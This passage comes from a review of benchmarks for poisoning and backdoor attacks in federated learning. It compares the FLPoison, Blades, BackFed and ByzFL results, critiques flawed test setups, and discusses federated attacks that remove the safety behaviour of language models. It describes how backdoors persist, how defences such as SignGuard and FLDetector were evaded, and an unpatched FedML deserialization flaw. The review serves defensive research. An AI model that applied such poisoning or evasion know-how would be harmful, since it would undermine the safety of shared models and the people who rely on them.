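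In the tenth experiment, the software ran outside a simulation, on 70 devices in the Theta Network, which lets developers run programs on other people's computers. Some devices had no graphics processor, and some had less than 500 megabytes of free storage, so Han and colleagues chose a very simple model. Pythia-1B would take about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the experiment provides little evidence about running language models on such devices.

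### The state of the code in 2026

As of August 2026, FedML's latest release was version 0.9.6, from February 2025. In June 2026, the software security company Snyk rated the package's maintenance as inactive in its assessment, *fedml*. Snyk found no commits in the previous six months, 122 open issues and 25 proposed changes awaiting a decision. Researchers can still download and modify the code, but they cannot count on anyone to fix bugs or add newer attacks.

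FedML itself has a security flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a remote attacker can exploit the way FedML's gRPC server, a communication component, converts incoming data into program objects. The developers did not respond when the person who reported the flaw contacted them. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) warns that an attacker could use the flaw to run arbitrary code.

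INCIBE lists versions up to 0.8.9 as affected, while Snyk lists every version as affected and gives no fix. A single-process simulation should not need the gRPC server, and FedML's two security examples use a different communication system. Anyone who uses gRPC to connect several machines would have to fix the flaw or keep the server off any network that outsiders can reach.

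## Other benchmarks, and why published results are hard to compare

Researchers have built several alternatives to FedSecurity, but their results conflict on which attacks are dangerous and which defences work, often because the tests differ. Attackers may take part in one round or in hundreds, honest clients may take one training step or twenty, and two programs may use the same name for different attacks.

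Four of these programs together cover most of the attacks and aggregation rules described so far. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) and ByzFL (González and colleagues) concentrate on Byzantine attacks. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers backdoors. FLPoison, which Zhang and colleagues built for their survey, covers both kinds of attack.

| | Blades | FLPoison | BackFed | ByzFL |
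|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 6 | 15 | 14 | 4, two of which also have self-tuning versions |
| Defences | 6 aggregation rules in the main tests | 17 | 17 | 10 aggregation rules and 4 ways to prepare updates for them |
| Models | Small image and motion-sensor classifiers | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 | LeNet, ResNet-18, an LSTM, ALBERT | The user's choice |
| Training algorithms | FedSGD, FedAvg | FedSGD, FedAvg, FedOPT | FedAvg with an adjustable server learning rate | Distributed SGD, FedAvg |
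| Language tasks | None | None | Sentiment analysis, next-word prediction | None |
| Privacy attacks | None | None | None | None |

None of the four can measure how much an update reveals about a client's data, but Blades shows that privacy noise can weaken a defence. When Li and colleagues added enough noise for an ε of 1 and made 10 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy on pictures of clothing fell almost to chance under every aggregation rule they tested. At an ε of 100, the noise made little difference.

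The programs also differ in what attackers know. In ByzFL, a self-tuning attacker tries many attack strengths and keeps the one that moves the server's result farthest from the honest average, which requires knowing the honest updates and the aggregation rule. BackFed's attackers know neither, so the same rule could look weaker in ByzFL than in BackFed.

Developers' descriptions of rival programs need checking. González and colleagues state that general frameworks, including FedML, do not natively simulate Byzantine attacks, but they overlook FedSecurity, the FedML component that does this. They also say that Blades is not designed to be extended, although Li and colleagues list extensibility among its design goals.

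### Local training steps change the ranking of attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and data split. They tested FedSGD and a version of FedOPT in which each client makes several passes over its data. Because they set FedOPT's server learning rate to 1, this version is the same as FedAvg when the server takes a plain average. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of local training, but not of a server optimiser such as Adam.

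The next table gives the model's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), averaged over all the defences. Lower numbers mean a more damaging attack.

| Attack | FedSGD, IID | FedOPT, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOPT, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 98.5 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 76.9 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5 | 81.4 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 56.8 |
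| Inner product manipulation | 67.3 | 71.2 | 42.1 | 45.0 |
| MinMax | 87.2 | 91.4 | 27.6 | 35.2 |
| Mimic | 95.9 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

With IID data, sign flipping did the most damage under FedSGD and A Little Is Enough did the most under FedOPT. With non-IID data, MinMax did more damage than either. This makes sense because non-IID data increase the distances between honest updates, and those distances limit how far MinMax can move its malicious updates.

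Zhang and colleagues conclude that every model-poisoning attack is stronger under FedSGD, but their own results for A Little Is Enough contradict this. With IID data, the attack cut accuracy to 53.1 per cent under FedOPT but only to 88.7 per cent under FedSGD. Its effect also depended on the dataset, and on the photographs in CIFAR-10, with FedSGD and IID data, it lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points.

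Li and colleagues' Blades benchmark produced nearly the opposite ranking. Sign flipping did little damage under FedSGD but a lot under FedAvg, while the A Little Is Enough and MinMax attacks were strong under FedSGD and weak under FedAvg.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because FLPoison and Blades use the name "sign flipping" for different attacks. In FLPoison, the client reverses its finished update, as described earlier. In Blades, the client reverses the gradient at every local step, so each step takes it further in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss is w²/2, the model starts at w = 1, and the client takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, as in Blades' FedAvg tests. Honest training multiplies w by 0.9 at each step and ends at 0.12, an update of −0.88. Reversing that update gives +0.88. Reversing every gradient multiplies w by 1.1 at each step and ends at 6.73, an update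 of +5.73, which is 6.5 times as large. With a single step, as in FedSGD, both versions give +0.1.

This explains why Blades' version became stronger with more local steps, but not why FLPoison's became weaker. The two studies also used different models, defences and shares of attackers. FLPoison lists one federation with 24 attackers among 50 clients and another with 4 among 20. Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 attackers among 50 clients, so the larger federation has one too many.

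### A defence can be among the best in one test and the worst in another

The ranking of defences in FLPoison also changes with the experimental setup. With FedSGD and non-IID digits, FoolsGold kept average accuracy at 81.1 per cent under model poisoning, second only to FLTrust. With FedOPT, its average was 41.5 per cent, below the 56.5 per cent of plain averaging. Median aggregation reached 91.9 per cent with FedSGD and IID data, but only 52.3 per cent with non-IID data.

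DnC did well in FLPoison under both algorithms, but in Blades it failed under FedAvg when only 5 per cent of clients used the stronger form of sign flipping. Li and colleagues point out that DnC and another defence, SignGuard, were originally tested only with FedSGD. SignGuard compares the proportions of positive and negative numbers in updates, so Li and colleagues got past it by changing the signs of half the numbers while keeping the proportions the same.

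ClippedClustering was the most reliable rule under FedAvg in Blades and withstood most of the attacks, but it failed in the earlier language-model test that mixed medical and mathematics clients. A good result on images is therefore weak evidence that a rule will protect a model's refusals.

The best defence also depends on the attacker's goal. This table shows FLPoison's averages for CIFAR-10 over both training algorithms and both data splits. The middle column covers attacks meant to ruin the model, and the last covers attacks meant to make it give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

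| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Median | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 67.4% | 17.9% |

FLTrust kept the model most accurate but failed to stop nearly half of the targeted attacks. Multi-Krum stopped most targeted attacks but protected accuracy less well. A paper that tested only one kind of attack could therefore recommend either defence, depending on which kind it tested.

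When a defence fails in a benchmark, the defence is not always the only cause. In Blades, four aggregation rules failed on pictures of clothing when 10 per cent of clients sent noise. Li and colleagues found that the honest clients' gradients had exploded, or grown so large that training broke down. Clipping the gradients or adding batch normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a steady range, reduced the problem.

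### Attack schedules and how long backdoors last

Dao and colleagues first trained each model without attackers, then let malicious clients attack for 300 rounds, then trained with only honest clients for another 300. The attacker controlled 10 per cent of the clients. As in the Neurotoxin tests, they measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stayed above 50 per cent after the attack ended.

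They also tested an attack in which all the malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates. The table compares the two schedules for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. For the long attack, the success rate is the average over its last 30 rounds.

| Aggregation rule | Long attack, success rate | Long attack, lifespan | Single-round attack, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 99.4% |
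| Median | 59.5% | 6 rounds | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 rounds | 0.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 70 rounds | 23.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 rounds | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 rounds | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 127 rounds | 0.0% |

Krum was the best rule against the long attack and one of the worst against the single-round attack. Dao and colleagues suggest that Krum chose a malicious update in the single-round attack because the enlarged updates, though far from the honest ones, were close to each other. The trimmed mean had the opposite problem, because it could remove enlarged updates but not the subtler ones of the long attack.

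The median did not lower the success rate of the long attack, which peaked at 90.9 per cent, but the backdoor faded within six rounds. The server's learning rate may explain part of that difference. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate makes a backdoor slower to plant and slower to fade. They used a rate of 0.1 for every defence that has this setting, so a backdoor could fade faster under a rule without it for that reason alone.

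A trigger tailored to the model was much harder to stop. With IBA, which trains a second network to generate the trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 100 per cent under plain averaging and still above 50 per cent when the test ended. Of the seven robust rules, only the robust learning rate brought the success rate during the attack below 100 per cent, to 60.8 per cent.

IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60 per cent before any client poisoned the model. Its trigger could fool a clean classifier, so much of its success did not come from a backdoor. Filtering updates cannot repair a weakness that the clean model already had, which also explains why the attack succeeded every time against Multi-Krum, even though that defence caught 81.8 per cent of the malicious updates.

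Multi-Krum also had an advantage, because Dao and colleagues supplied it with the number of malicious updates to expect in each round. It therefore rejected no updates in rounds without attackers, and its reported false positive rate of zero follows from this set-up. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a different writer, it detected only 26.3 per cent of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, compared with 83.0 per cent on CIFAR-10.

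Low attack success can also be a side effect of a poor model. The robust learning rate defence kept the fixed trigger's success rate at 0.2 per cent on FEMNIST. But in a separate run without attackers, a model trained with this defence reached 27.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent with plain averaging.

BackFed's language tests cover much less. Dao and colleagues trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, to predict the next word in Reddit comments, and ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of tweets. They ran one attack, model replacement, without any defence. Its success rate stayed above 95 per cent during the attack and for all 200 rounds of honest training afterwards. In the Reddit test, the attacker taught the model to complete a harmless phrase with a natural ending that honest clients' comments would seldom contradict.

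All of BackFed's models have fewer than 20 million parameters, so Llama-2-7B is more than 300 times as large as any of them. BackFed's tests also used neither LoRA nor refusal training. They show that backdoors can last in small language models, but not how long one would last in a large chat model.

### Faults in published tests

Many papers cannot be compared because their attackers follow different schedules. Some researchers let an attacker take part once, others at fixed intervals, and others in every round for a while. The distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among clients, originally had all the attackers take part together. When Dao and colleagues picked clients at random instead, it succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2 per cent for an attack that used the whole trigger. The distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer when they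 restored the original schedule.

Experiments also differ in whether the malicious clients share a dataset. Neurotoxin worked better when they did. With separate datasets, the attackers' updates pointed in different directions and affected more of the parameters that Neurotoxin is meant to leave to honest clients. Papers often do not treat this as a setting, although it can change the result.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code. Most attacks on images add the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can change only the original picture. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 1, and divides the result by 0.5. A trigger value of 2 would then correspond to an impossible brightness of 1.5. The published code for A3FL, another attack with a tailored trigger, allowed such values. When Dao and colleagues corrected it, the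 attack became significantly less effective, though they do not say by how much.

A similar mistake could occur with text. A tokeniser may split a typed trigger into different tokens depending on the words around it, so an experimenter who inserts the trigger's tokens directly could test an input that no user can type.

Other mistakes favour the attacker. The code for the 3DFed attack miscalculated distances in its version of the DeepSight defence, which made malicious updates harder to detect. Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so its success rate may partly measure memorisation.

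Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that easy tests were common:

- About 30 per cent relied on MNIST alone.
- About half used IID data.
- About 40 per cent used simple attacks such as random noise or sign flipping.
- Only 24 per cent simulated a large federation of devices.
- Only 4 per cent reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

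Khan and colleagues then repeated some tests under harder conditions. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST against a standard attack, but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. They next designed an attack that stays close to FLDetector's predictions. With FedAvg, the detector then missed every attacker on MNIST as well, whether 5 or 20 per cent of the clients were malicious.

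The way the data is divided among clients can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One common method sorts clients into groups that each favour one category, which leaves clients within a group with nearly identical data. Under a strong attack on pictures of clothing, the trimmed mean kept 75 per cent accuracy with the most uneven split of this kind, but only 59 per cent with an uneven Dirichlet split, in which every client's data differs. An attack tuned to the data lowered accuracy on the Dirichlet split to 51 per cent.

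Khan and colleagues recommend FedAvg over FedSGD because it needs fewer rounds and so gives attackers less time. On MNIST, an attack cut accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, but only from 98 to 96 per cent over 50 rounds of FedAvg. Because both the algorithm and the length of the attack changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Blades' results for sign-flipping attacks show that FedAvg can also be more vulnerable than FedSGD, so defences should be tested with both.

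Overall accuracy can also hide damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures in every category but one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48 per cent, higher than the 43 per cent for the balanced dataset, because the model still did fairly well on the largest category, but the average accuracy per category was 27 per cent.

An attack can look weaker in a large federation. In a test with over 300,000 Stack Overflow users, Khan and colleagues found that an attack by 20 per cent of the clients badly damaged a small next-word prediction model, but an attack by fewer than 2 per cent had no effect, even with plain averaging. The smaller share is more realistic for phones, since 20 per cent would mean compromising about 60,000 devices.

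### Test beds for large language models

Tests of safety attacks on large language models have begun to share some parts. Tao and colleagues tested Safe-FedLLM using OpenFedLLM, a framework for federated training of language models, and Ye and colleagues' attack set-up. They kept the same data sources and safety metrics but used newer models, and the attack worked on those too.

The scores are harder to compare across the two papers. Tao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to mark answers for helpfulness. Their unattacked Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.72 out of 10 with LMSYS-Chat, while Ye and colleagues' unattacked Llama-2-7B scored 4.19. The newer model's lower score may reflect a stricter marker rather than less helpful answers.

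Tao and colleagues' results also give a rough measure of how much scores vary by chance. They report an unattacked model twice for each honest dataset, once alongside the results for each source of malicious data. With no malicious clients, the two set-ups should be the same. Yet on WildChat, 84.8 per cent of answers contained a stock refusal phrase in one case and 82.3 per cent in the other, and the MD-Judge safety scores were 53.9 and 52.7. On LMSYS-Chat, the helpfulness scores differed by 0.18. Differences of this size between two defences therefore mean little without repeated runs, though the drop in safety under attack is far too large to be due to chance.

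Developers of other defences for language models still use their own tests. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that a backdoor with a fixed trigger succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time with plain averaging, 23.4 per cent with Krum and 6.8 per cent with its own method, and credits the last figure to a coordinate-wise median. In BackFed's long attack on CIFAR-10, the median did not reduce the success rate. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ. SafeLM's figure cannot be used to rank it against Safe-FedLLM either, because Safe-FedLLM's developers measured how often a model gives unsafe answers without any trigger.

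Another limitation of Ye and colleagues' set-up is that the honest clients all draw on the same collection of conversations. FedLLM-Bench, a benchmark for federated language models, could supply clients whose data differ in more realistic ways. Adding the existing malicious datasets to FedLLM-Bench would test whether a defence can tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual text.

### What a fair comparison has to control

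A fair test changes one thing at a time. To compare defences, a researcher should change only the defence, then repeat the whole comparison under other conditions.

| Part of the test | Keep the same for every defence | Vary between comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Starting parameters, trainable layers, LoRA rank | Model family, size and rank |
| Honest clients | Which client holds which examples | How much the clients differ |
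| Attackers | Their number, data, knowledge and schedule | Their share, aim and timing |
| Training | Rounds, local steps, learning rates | FedSGD, FedAvg and other server optimisers |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried, and the data used to choose them | Right and wrong guesses about the number of attackers |
| Scoring | Test questions, judge model, baseline without an attack | Triggered, ordinary and disguised inputs |

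If the server picks clients at random separately for each defence, one defence may face more attackers than another. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 clients each round, so about a third of rounds have no attacker and about a quarter have two or more. Using the same list of selected clients for every defence removes this problem, and repeating the test with several lists shows how much the results depend on the draw.

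Defences should usually be compared under the same attack, except when the attacker knows the defence. An update designed to pass FLDetector may be easy for Krum to reject, so each defence needs an attack designed against it. Researchers can instead give every attacker the same resources, such as the number of malicious clients, access to honest updates and the number of attempts to tune the attack.

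Averages over attacks can also mislead. If one defence keeps accuracy at 90, 90 and 30 per cent against three attacks and another keeps it at 70 per cent against all three, both average 70 per cent, but an attacker who can choose among the attacks would reduce the first to 30 per cent. ByzFL, by González and colleagues, therefore reports the result for the most damaging attack, but it uses the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack. A model that peaked at 80 per cent and then collapsed to 10 per cent would still count as 80 per cent, so a comparison should also report the final accuracy.

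Running FLPoison's 2,040 combinations on large language models would take about 220 days, one after another and without repeats, if each run took 2 hours and 35 minutes, as in Tao and colleagues' tests. A smaller design with five defences, four attacks, two schedules, two data splits and three repeats would need 240 runs. These would take about 26 days one after another, or less if split across several machines.

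Researchers can reduce computation further by saving updates and running many detectors on the same round without training again. Saved updates cannot replace full runs, though, because rejecting an update changes the shared model and therefore the updates that every client sends in the next round.
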